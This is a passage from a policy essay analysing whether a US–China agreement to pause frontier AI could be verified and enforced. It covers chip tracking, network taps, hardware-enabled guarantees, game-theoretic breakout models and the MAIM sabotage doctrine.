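| Records of training runs | Whether the work matches what the operator declared | Chips outside the system | Designs and early work |
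| Chips that report their own use | Whether each chip is following agreed rules | Older chips, and any that an owner has tampered with | Needs new hardware |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Small, loyal teams | Available now, but unpredictable |

Chips are a good place to start because frontier training needs thousands of them, and they are expensive and specialised. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it. New chips are the easiest to track. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes auditors working inside the factories. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues would not rely on owners to declare them, because each government would assume the other was hiding some.

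Plan A's supporters estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Whether that is enough depends on what countries promise. If the world has chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, the remaining 1 percent is equivalent to 200,000. Together, those chips would pass the MIRI limit in under four hours. Most of them would probably belong to many small owners with nothing to hide, but the MIRI draft still depends on finding nearly all of them. Plan A can tolerate a larger gap, because its declared projects keep advancing with the other 99 percent and a secret project would struggle to keep up.

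Satellites can find large undeclared data centres because the buildings, cooling equipment and power connections are hard to miss. They are less reliable for estimating total capacity. One widely quoted estimate put American data-centre capacity under construction for 2026 at only about 5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis' *Stop saying half of 2026 US datacenter*, which draws on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, replies that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that. SemiAnalysis has an interest in the dispute because it sells its own figures, but such a large disagreement about an open country is reason to doubt any count of sites in a closed one.

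Intelligence agencies have better images than private analysts, and they can combine them with electricity records and shipping data. But high electricity use shows only that computers are busy, not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

Inspectors on site can at least establish which computers are there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leaves. This would be easier if each country first gathered its chips in a few declared facilities. *Article V* of a related draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that inspectors could then also confirm that chips were switched off. This is the simplest case to check, because inspectors do not need to know anything about the owner's models.

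To check chips that stay on, inspectors need a record of the chips' work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device copies all the traffic in and out and stores a timestamped hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors can later choose a piece of traffic and ask the operator which job produced it. If the operator's answer does not match the hash, there was undeclared activity.

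*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* adds a second stage, in which inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work on a machine they trust. The sample can be small. If inspectors rerun one job in a thousand, chosen at random, they have a 63 percent chance of catching a country that falsified 1,000 jobs, and a 99 percent chance if it falsified 5,000.

The operator may not trust a machine that the inspectors trust, because the machine has to run the operator's code and could leak it. Inspectors could ask for less detail, such as the total compute used in training, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such totals are not enough to rule out covert development. The MIRI draft's central limit is a total of this kind, which is another reason the draft needs inspectors to examine training methods too.

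Engineers have not yet shown that such a system works at full scale. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsettled problems, including whether a split optical signal would need amplifying and whether manufacturers could make enough of the equipment in time, and recommends a trial in a data centre that only runs existing models. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that some work on that is in progress. The equipment may not be very expensive. Plan A's supporters expect the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

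Astral Codex Ten puts the verification technology one to two years away. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment describes core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The project's scenario nevertheless goes from prototypes to near-total coverage of the world's compute in about three years. Astral Codex Ten and Friedman could both be right, since building a device that works is much easier than installing it in every large data centre in two rival countries.

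Another approach is to build the check into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. This processor monitors the instructions and data that reach the AI chip, checks them against a set of rules, and can block any work that breaks them. It can also issue a signed report that the chip has complied.

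The guarantees are flexible because the rules can change after the chip is sold. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that training above 10²⁴ operations needs a licence. Both sign the new rule, and the second processor accepts it only if both signatures are valid. It then counts the operations in each training run and halts any run that reaches the limit without a licence. To lower the limit later, the countries can sign another rule without replacing the chips.

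In principle this comes closest to solving Coe and Vaynman's dilemma, since an inspector would receive proof of compliance without seeing the model. But both governments would have to trust the design and the factory. Beijing might suspect an American company of building in a back door, and Washington might suspect Chinese engineers of finding a way into the case. Chips already in use do not have the second processor, so the guarantee would extend to more chips only as fast as owners replaced the old ones.

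A simpler version would have each chip prove roughly where it is. Scher and colleagues consider such remote checks immature and doubt they would work on chips that inspectors had not already located. They would therefore begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access, then reduce the visits as the hardware improved.

People can reveal things that equipment would not. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and to notice if a group of leading researchers stopped publishing. A whistleblower might also expose a site that every other check had missed. But the Soviet biological programme ran for well over a decade after the treaty before Pasechnik defected, and an AI project might need much less time. Speaking to foreign inspectors would also carry a greater personal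 risk for researchers in China than for most Americans.

Governments could begin some of this work alone. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre as a test, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring a rival's compute without its help. Because IFP also recommends extending the American lead, Chinese officials might wonder whether the test was preparation for an agreement or for watching them more closely.

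### Telling a superintelligence project from ordinary AI

Biological weapons were hard to control partly because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose two tests for whether arms control can work on a technology with both civilian and military uses. The first is whether inspectors can tell the military uses from the civilian ones. If they can, a brief look may be enough. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's economy and armed forces, since inspections expose more secrets when it is deeply embedded. Agreements are hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is deeply embedded, because inspectors then have to look closely at things states most want to hide.

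Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project passes both tests. Their argument is strongest for the kind of project they were writing about, a national effort like the Manhattan Project, with its own enormous data centres and a small staff. Inspectors could recognise such a project by its size, and inspecting it would disrupt little else because the rest of the economy would not yet depend on it.

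If an agreement bans all training above a certain scale, there is good reason to think that inspectors could tell permitted runs from banned ones. They would have to measure the size of a run, but they would not need to know whether the model is for soldiers or office workers, or what its developers intend. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of this kind, which applies to every large training run.

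But developers could build superintelligence without a separate project. The leading American companies train their most capable models in data centres like those that serve their customers, often on the same kinds of chips. China's "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI throughout the economy. If frontier AI is already part of how banks, hospitals and armies work, a superintelligence project that grows out of it does not clearly pass the second test. An inspector checking for forbidden training would be working among computers that handle private messages, company secrets and possibly military plans.

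Plan A would move research into its own data centres to restore the separation. Inspectors could then concentrate on those centres and would only need to confirm that the others were running approved models. This would probably help more than any new monitoring device, but companies would have to reorganise much of their equipment before the agreement could give either government much assurance.

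Algorithms are harder to separate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress. An inspector cannot count ideas, and a researcher may find one while doing work the agreement allows. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that data centre restrictions would not prevent extinction if researchers discovered how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that Plan A makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress.

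A third point in that discussion is more troubling for any agreement. If both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret, and neither could verify that the other wasn't doing so. Openness would not help, because both governments would then learn of the algorithm at the same time.

Katzke and Futerman's claim is reasonable for a project that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, but weakens as frontier AI spreads through the economy and training becomes more efficient. An adviser who accepts their argument should want an agreement soon, while compute use still distinguishes a superintelligence project from everything else.

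### Who holds power afterwards

Friedman argues that even if every check worked, the two countries would still have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who sees the frontier research, who sets the limits, and how they share the gains. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions he thinks Washington is least likely to accept. An agreement that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In his words, verification "cannot create a bargaining range" if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

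Gan's formulas can show when a bargaining range exists. Let s be a country's share of control while both restrain, in place of the equal shares in Gan's baseline. With Gan's other values, the country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone if

0.9(1 + 4s) − 0.2 > 5(1 − p₁) − 0.8

where p₁ is the risk of catastrophe from a lone racer. The table gives the smallest share that each country would accept, and the divisions that would satisfy both.

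| Risk from a lone racer | Smallest acceptable share | Divisions both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | None |
| 0.4 | 42% | From 42–58 to 58–42 |
| 0.5 | 28% | From 28–72 to 72–28 |

Friedman's point holds in this example, because better inspections would not change any of these numbers. The range widens as the danger of racing alone grows. At a risk of 0.5, Beijing would accept an agreement that left the United States with 70 percent of the control. At 0.4 it would not, and Washington would have to give up some of its lead to keep China in the agreement.

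The AI Futures Project holds that nobody should have too much power. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that having several companies spread across several countries helps prevent an extreme concentration of power, and that public research lets the others catch up with any company that gets ahead. In the table, this means a nearly equal division, which is the most likely to satisfy both sides but also requires the leading country to give up the most.

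According to Friedman, the authors also expect Chinese leaders to change their minds once they appreciate what superintelligence could do. If those leaders then raised their estimate of the danger, China would move down the table and more divisions would be acceptable. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer less capable AI that they controlled themselves. They might also conclude that control was worth more than they had thought. If the value of control in Gan's formulas doubled to 8 while the risk stayed at 0.4, each country would demand at least 54 percent, and no division would satisfy both.

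*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* addresses a related objection from another critic. In the discussion of that response, one contributor attributes almost the whole dispute to disagreement over whether AI much smarter than humans is possible. That may be true of Krier, but it does not answer Friedman's argument, which works even if both governments are convinced that such AI is possible.

The bargain gets harder over time because Plan A lets Chinese companies catch up gradually, so the United States' share of control would shrink each year that it kept its word. A division that Washington accepted at the start could fall outside the range before 2040. Friedman reports that the authors see about a 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

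He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, and treat Plan A as a distant goal. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Both approaches would let each government learn how the balance of power was shifting before it made an irreversible concession, though neither settles how the two governments should ultimately divide power.

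## Whether cheating could be answered in time

An inspector who finds a secret AI project helps the other country only if that country can still respond. The response window is the time in which it can answer a discovered breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. An adviser has to compare this window with how long discovery and response would take.

### Collecting, judging and responding

American officials faced this problem when they negotiated the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Gan cites a US government assessment from May 1989 that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating would be strategically significant, and having countermeasures ready in time. The Congressional Research Service (1982) had similarly distinguished monitoring, which is collecting data, from verification, which includes deciding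 what the data mean and how to respond.

START let each side collect a great deal of information about the other's forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) lists twelve types of inspection and exhibition, plus continuous monitoring at the plants that assembled mobile missiles. The two sides also had to exchange unencrypted data from every test flight of a long-range missile, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Even so, nobody expected to see everything. In his June 1989 *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brent Scowcroft asked President Bush whether a treaty with "inherent verification uncertainties" was well suited to American interests.

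*Verifying START*, an Arms Control Association article, argued that both sides would keep retaliatory forces so large that only large-scale cheating would be militarily significant, and that the United States could easily detect it. According to The Washington Times (2010), the State Department pointed out that American bombers and missiles could carry many more warheads than the later New START treaty allowed, so a Russian breakout would meet a "timely and very significant" response.

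Governments can easily neglect the middle task. When the Senate approved START, it required an assessment of the military gains and losses from arms control treaties. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the physicist David Hafemeister complains that the executive branch focused on smaller issues and never made the assessment.

An AI agreement would have less margin for error than a nuclear one. A few hidden missiles could not have disarmed a country that had thousands of warheads, but one hidden AI project might be enough to give a country a decisive lead. The closest equivalent of a spare warhead is an idle data centre that could quickly resume frontier training. But a country could also use it for its own breakout, so each side would want to keep a reserve and would distrust the other's.

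### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan's agreement game is a numerical model of whether inspectors would catch a cheating country in time. Two countries sign a pause and pay for monitoring, then each secretly decides whether to comply. If inspectors discover a breakout within the response window, the other country can return to racing. The game has no other penalty, such as sanctions or sabotage, so it shows how well an agreement could work without a compute threat.

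Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout, so that m = 0.03 means roughly a 3 percent chance each month, and let w be the length of the window in months. The chance that a breakout goes undiscovered for the whole window is e^(−mw). A country that cheats while its rival complies gets T if nobody discovers it in time, and R if somebody does, because the rival starts racing too. Complying pays C. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if

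C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the lowest rate of discovery that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w

T − R is what a successful breakout gains over a mutual race, and C − R is what compliance gains. With Gan's baseline payoffs these are 2.2 and 1.5, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.0319 per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project and would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it in time.

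Even a 32 percent chance of the worse outcome is enough to cancel the expected gain from cheating, because the cheat risks losing a valuable agreement. It gets 3.2 with a probability of 68 percent and 1.0 with a probability of 32 percent, which averages about 2.5, the same as it would have got by complying.

The weakness is that a country that cheats anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Its leaders might cheat because they value control more than inspectors had assumed. If control were worth 5 to them instead of 4, Gan's payoff formulas would give 2.95 for complying and an average of about 3.14 for cheating at the same level of monitoring. A modest error about the rival's motives could therefore leave the agreement unable to deter cheating, and the cheating would probably succeed.

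A 90 percent chance of timely discovery would require m = 0.19, six times the minimum, and neither country would accept that much monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and no country will give up more than it gains from having an agreement. So m cannot exceed (C − R)/27, which is 0.0556. If both countries monitored at that level, they would discover 49 percent of breakouts within 12 months, and the agreement would be worth no more to them than a race.

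The country that discovers the breakout must also be willing to respond. Restarting yields R and continuing to wait yields S, so the threat to restart is credible only if R is greater than S. That condition holds in Gan's baseline, where R is 1.0 and S is 0.6. In a game of Chicken, S is higher than R, so even perfect inspections would not deter a cheater who knew that its rival would rather wait than race.

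### Why the window shrinks

Gan measures the window for answering cheating by how long the follower would need to overtake a leader that had stopped. At the start of the pause, this would take 12 months, although the follower is only six months behind. In Gan's calibration, 81 percent of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the follower catches up, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

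But both countries keep adding compute during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret project that began two years into the pause would therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that began on the first day. The gap between the two countries' best models would look the same as before, but the follower could close it in less than half the time.

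| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Lowest m that deters a breakout | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Mutual racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need. Their preference changes in month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. Gan calls cooperation before that point supportable, meaning both countries could rationally accept the agreement and keep it.

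A fixed inspection standard would hide this problem. Suppose the agreement required inspectors to discover any breakout within a year. If the follower cheated in month 12 and the inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time or an earlier date for ending the pause.

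The date when cooperation stops being supportable depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change from Gan's baseline | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
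| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. A breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ended, so the game no longer applies after that point.

Under matched safety research, the follower does as much AI safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this too. This makes cooperation safer without making a breakout faster. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk left after a full 36-month pause by about a third, and applies the same cut to the risk in the game. C rises from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and gives both countries more reason to pay for monitoring. There would still be an improvement even if inspecting the safety work raised the cost of monitoring by a quarter.

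Any delay in restarting uses up part of the window. A country that has moved its researchers to other work, or switched off its chips so that inspectors can check them easily, may need weeks to resume. In Gan's example, each month of delay takes away about four months of supportable cooperation, so it may be worth keeping a paused research team together even if doing so looks suspicious.

A cap on new data centres could also help, since compute growth shortens the time available to respond. But if better training methods kept appearing, a secret project could still speed up without new chips.

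### Closer rivals have less time

In the baseline, the follower has far less compute than the leader. If it had as much compute but were still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even without copying anything, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the two countries could not begin an agreement. They could if monitoring cost half as much, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

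If the two countries' models are equally capable, a country that cheats takes the lead immediately, so how long cooperation can be sustained depends on how large a lead has to be to matter. If a breakout becomes decisive after a year's worth of full-speed progress, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, it can't be sustained at any point.

This is a problem for Plan A, which lets Chinese companies catch up partly so that both governments will accept the deal. Gan notes that Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, from 2035 to 2040. A more equal balance might make Beijing more willing to sign, but it would leave Washington less time to respond if Beijing cheated.

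Washington could make the agreement last longer by giving Beijing more say over AI, but giving Beijing more chips might shorten it. If the leader would hold 55 percent of the control whenever both countries restrain or both race, the last month in which the agreement can be supported falls from 18.9 to 10.8, because the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to cheat. If the leader would hold only 45 percent, the last month rises to 25.7.

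### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the dates as consequences of chosen inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented. The model calculates the follower's response window but assumes that, throughout the pause, the leader's breakout would take 12 months to become decisive. The leader's compute is also growing, however, and if the leader's window shrinks in the same way, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 12.4.

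Being overtaken also may not mean losing. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the whole 36-month pause. The follower passes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts with much more research capacity and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. This breakout would fail if what matters is finishing first, so Gan's window is the right one only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's data centres or weapons.

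Greater danger strengthens the case for an agreement, but it can also weaken the threat that is supposed to hold the agreement together. In the simulations behind Gan's model, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would do better to stay paused than to join the race, so nobody would believe its threat to restart. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and cooperation can be sustained, but only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible immediately, but the countries gain so little from cooperation that they stop being willing to pay for monitoring almost at once.

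Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they had a 1 percent chance each month of wrongly reporting a breakout, the chance of at least one false report over 19 months would be about 17 percent. If each report restarted the race, the agreement could collapse even if no country had cheated. More sensitive monitoring might catch more cheating but also raise more false alarms.

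The START assessment's middle task could prevent some of them. A country that finds a few unexplained chips does not have to treat them as a decisive breakout. It could demand extra inspections first, if the window left enough time. But late in a long pause, a government might have to respond before it knew how serious the violation was.

Even if all of Gan's assumptions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to cheat does better by racing from the start than by waiting for inspectors to catch it. Monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government still has to believe that the other will cooperate.

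### The same monitoring in a Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt version of Gan's game, where a lone racer is as dangerous as two, the payoffs C, T, R and S are 2.5, 2.2, 1.0 and 0.4. T − R is now 1.2 and C − R is still 1.5, so the ratio in the monitoring condition is 0.8 and its logarithm is −0.22. Since a rate of discovery cannot be negative, any rate satisfies the condition, including zero. A country that expected its rival to comply would therefore prefer to comply too, even if it were certain that its cheating would go undetected.

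Monitoring is still useful in a Stag Hunt because it makes misplaced trust less dangerous. A country that complies while its rival races gets R if it finds out in time and starts racing too, and S if it doesn't. The chance of being caught in time also lowers the expected payoff from cheating. Both effects lower the confidence threshold, which the table below shows for both games, assuming that inspectors are equally likely to catch either country in time.

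| Chance of discovering a breakout in time | Confidence needed in Gan's Prisoner's Dilemma | Confidence needed in the Stag Hunt version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No level is enough | 67% |
| 20% | No level is enough | 47% |
| 40% | 57% | 32% |
| 60% | 21% | 19% |

In Gan's baseline, a 32 percent chance of discovery is just enough to deter a breakout, but at that level each country would comply only if it were completely certain that the other would too. Above that level, cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying with an agreement that the rival keeps, so inspections in effect turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium in Gan's game, and a government can accept good inspections and still refuse to trust its rival.

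The two games differ most when monitoring is weak. With a 12-month window, monitoring that has a 20 percent chance of discovering cheating lowers each country's payoff by about 0.5, a third of what it gains from cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, this is enough to make restraint the safer choice, because each country needs to be less than 50 percent confident that the other will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is worthless. A 40 percent chance lowers the payoff by about 1.15, or three quarters of the gain, and each country in the Prisoner's Dilemma would still have to be 57 percent confident of the other's cooperation. At Gan's baseline cost, neither country would choose monitoring with a 60 percent chance in either game.

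The shrinking window also does less harm in a Stag Hunt. Suppose the countries keep their initial monitoring rates while the window shrinks to 5.74 months in both games. In the Stag Hunt, the chance of timely discovery falls from 20 to 10 percent, and the confidence each country needs in the other's cooperation rises from 47 to 56 percent. Two countries that had kept the agreement for two years might well have that much confidence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the chance of timely discovery falls from 40 to 22 percent, and no level of confidence is enough to sustain the agreement.

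An adviser with good evidence that both countries are in a Stag Hunt can therefore accept weaker inspections and a longer pause. But they are in one only if p₁, the risk from a lone racer, is above 0.34 and both governments believe it is. If Washington is unsure whether Beijing believes this, it should pay the extra cost of the monitoring that a Prisoner's Dilemma requires, as insurance against having misread Beijing.

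### Chips that report and chips that refuse

If inspections cannot find cheating quickly enough, the chips themselves might prevent it. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees described earlier add a second processor that can either report what an AI chip is doing or block forbidden work. In *Part III* of their reports on these guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask which kind of agreement would be harder to break.

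Under an agreement that only detects violations, each government keeps full control of its chips and can break the rules at any time, but others will soon see that it has done so or has stopped proving its compliance. If the agreement instead blocks violations, no government can lift the restrictions without the others' signatures. A country could leave only gradually, by making new chips without the second processor, which would give its rivals time to react.

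Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement that only detects violations would probably be more stable than one that also blocks them, provided that it dealt with the dangers that led to it. A country gains less from cheating when its rival can respond immediately. If chips enforced the rules and one country secretly found a way around them, its rival might discover the cheating and still be unable to race, because the rival's chips would remain restricted. Gan's model would count the time needed to unlock those chips as part of the delay in restarting. With Gan's other assumptions, a two-month delay would bring the last supportable month down to 10.9.

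They support this conclusion with a simple model. Mutual cooperation is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Cooperation is stable if

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × first cheat's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, cooperation is stable as long as the first country to cheat has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to 56 percent. Quick discovery keeps the cheat's chances close to even, while a long head start could push them above the limit. (The paper also says that cooperation is stable whatever the cheat's chances if the risk exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning. Its own formula gives 1 minus that fraction, so if winning is worth 3, the risk has to exceed 67 percent, not 33.)

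The worst case for a blocking agreement is a software flaw that lifts the restrictions on huge numbers of chips at once. A country that found such a flaw could train whatever it liked, then refuse to sign any rule change that would lift the restrictions on everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each version of the rules should expire, perhaps after three months, so that chip owners have to install new ones. But if an extension needed every government's signature, the cheating country could also shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to sign. They would therefore let a smaller group of governments extend the old rules. That would keep the chips running, but the old restrictions would still stop rivals from using them to respond to the cheating.

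Detecting a violation could set off a race that is faster and less careful than the one the agreement stopped, because both countries would still have enormous numbers of unrestricted chips and could switch them to forbidden training immediately. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this danger might make the agreement more stable by making it riskier to cheat first. But it could also make the other country reluctant to respond, as in Gan's most dangerous scenario.

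Faster AI progress would strain both kinds of agreement. Where chips only report, a cheat would need less time to build a decisive lead after its rival found out. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought that a cheat facing nearly continuous checks would have to win within hours, which did not seem plausible at the time. Most checks available to governments now are much slower. Where chips block forbidden work, governments would have to agree on new rules more often, and any of them could hold out for concessions each time. A flaw that went unnoticed for a month would also give the cheat a larger lead.

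Gan finds that the speed of AI progress barely affects how long an agreement lasts. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating the coding work in AI research to surpassing top human experts, the last month in which the agreement can be supported moves only from 18.9 to 19.1. But this test fixes the follower's initial catch-up time at 12 months, so it leaves out the main way faster progress could shorten the window.

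Aarne and Petrie also describe a compromise in which chips would block a few especially dangerous kinds of training and governments would share test results for other powerful models. The agreement could then prevent training that might prove decisive before anyone could respond, and rely on detection where there was more time. Negotiators would still have to decide how a country could unlock its chips after a rival cheated. If one government could unlock them alone, the chips would no longer prevent a sudden breakout, but if it needed its rival's signature, the cheating country could withhold it.

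## Whether threats against a rival's compute would work better

In Gan's agreement game, a country that discovers a breakout can only go back to racing, and if it finds out too late, it has no response left. A threat against the rival's compute would give it a response even then. Governments could also make such threats without signing an agreement, and supporters of MAIM expect them to. An adviser should judge the threats as strictly as the agreement, by asking whether each side could see what the other was doing and whether it would act in time.

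### The case for MAIM

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if the United States were about to build superintelligence, China would have a reason to stop the project whether or not the United States could control the system. An uncontrolled system would endanger everyone, including China, and the United States could use a controlled one to dominate China. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project if China were ahead.

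American promises would do little to reassure Beijing. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that once the United States had a decisive advantage, ordinary international pressure could no longer make it keep those promises. He suggests that Washington could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much.

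Great powers have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear weapons. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is a better precedent because someone used it.

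Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and, in the worst case, wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that a country would struggle to protect its project. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a disloyal employee could still sabotage it.

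They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. No treaty is needed, only a shared understanding that rivals will disable any project that threatens their survival. They do suggest ways to make the standoff safer:

- Governments would tell each other which acts would bring which responses.
- They would prepare cyberattacks so that they did not have to rely on missiles.
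- They would build large data centres far from cities.
- They would agree not to fortify those data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972.
- They would allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt. They say armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid, which implies that T is greater than C. They also say each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work, which can happen in a Stag Hunt too. Verification could ease that suspicion, so their case against a halt is weaker if both countries prefer C to T and inspectors can detect secret work.

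Delaney tests the claim that MAIM is already the default by splitting it into three steps. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American development by at least six months. If it did, he gives another 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent, which is far too low to call MAIM the default. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and they may understate how well threats work, since a threat that worked perfectly would never lead to an attack.

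Neither government has said that it follows such a policy. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from February 2026, Mazarr saw no sign that either side expected a sudden strategic defeat. But the idea is gaining support in Washington. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the think tank CNAS, urges American officials to rehearse scenarios in which they might intervene to block a Chinese AGI project.

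### Seeing the project

A government can only carry out a threat against a rival's compute if it knows when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes how a government could miss a real breakthrough and let its rival win, or attack a harmless project. For example, Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips and not realise that they were for a national cloud service.

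Counting chips would not prevent either mistake. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than American frontier models. Arnold cites a report that R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A government watching only data centres could miss an advance in algorithms until the finished model appeared.

Threats also give governments more reason to hide their progress. An honest country under an agreement wants its rival to see that it has stopped, but a country making progress under MAIM wants to seem behind, and Arnold expects governments to spread false information to give that impression. They would also have trouble telling a spy who was monitoring their AI work from one who was stealing it.

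Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. Both points are fair, but a government that relies on compute threats has to attack on uncertain evidence, and it cannot undo an attack. If it instead suspects a breach of an agreement, it can ask for another inspection or restart its own research, and reverse either step if it turns out to be wrong.

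Inspections might not make the threat work either, because a country that has openly threatened to attack could use them to choose its targets. Arnold's objection therefore still holds, although more transparency would weaken it.

One side might also be able to observe the other's AI projects more easily. Arnold thinks China has this advantage, because security at American companies is lax and leading Chinese companies work closely with their government. Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that for mutual threats to work, security has to be strong enough to keep AI systems from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of security for AI companies, so that rivals can see more and have less need for missiles.

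### Drawing a line

A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation, and Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equivalent. A country could advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war, a tactic called salami slicing. If American models improved a little every month, for example, Beijing would have no obvious point at which to attack.

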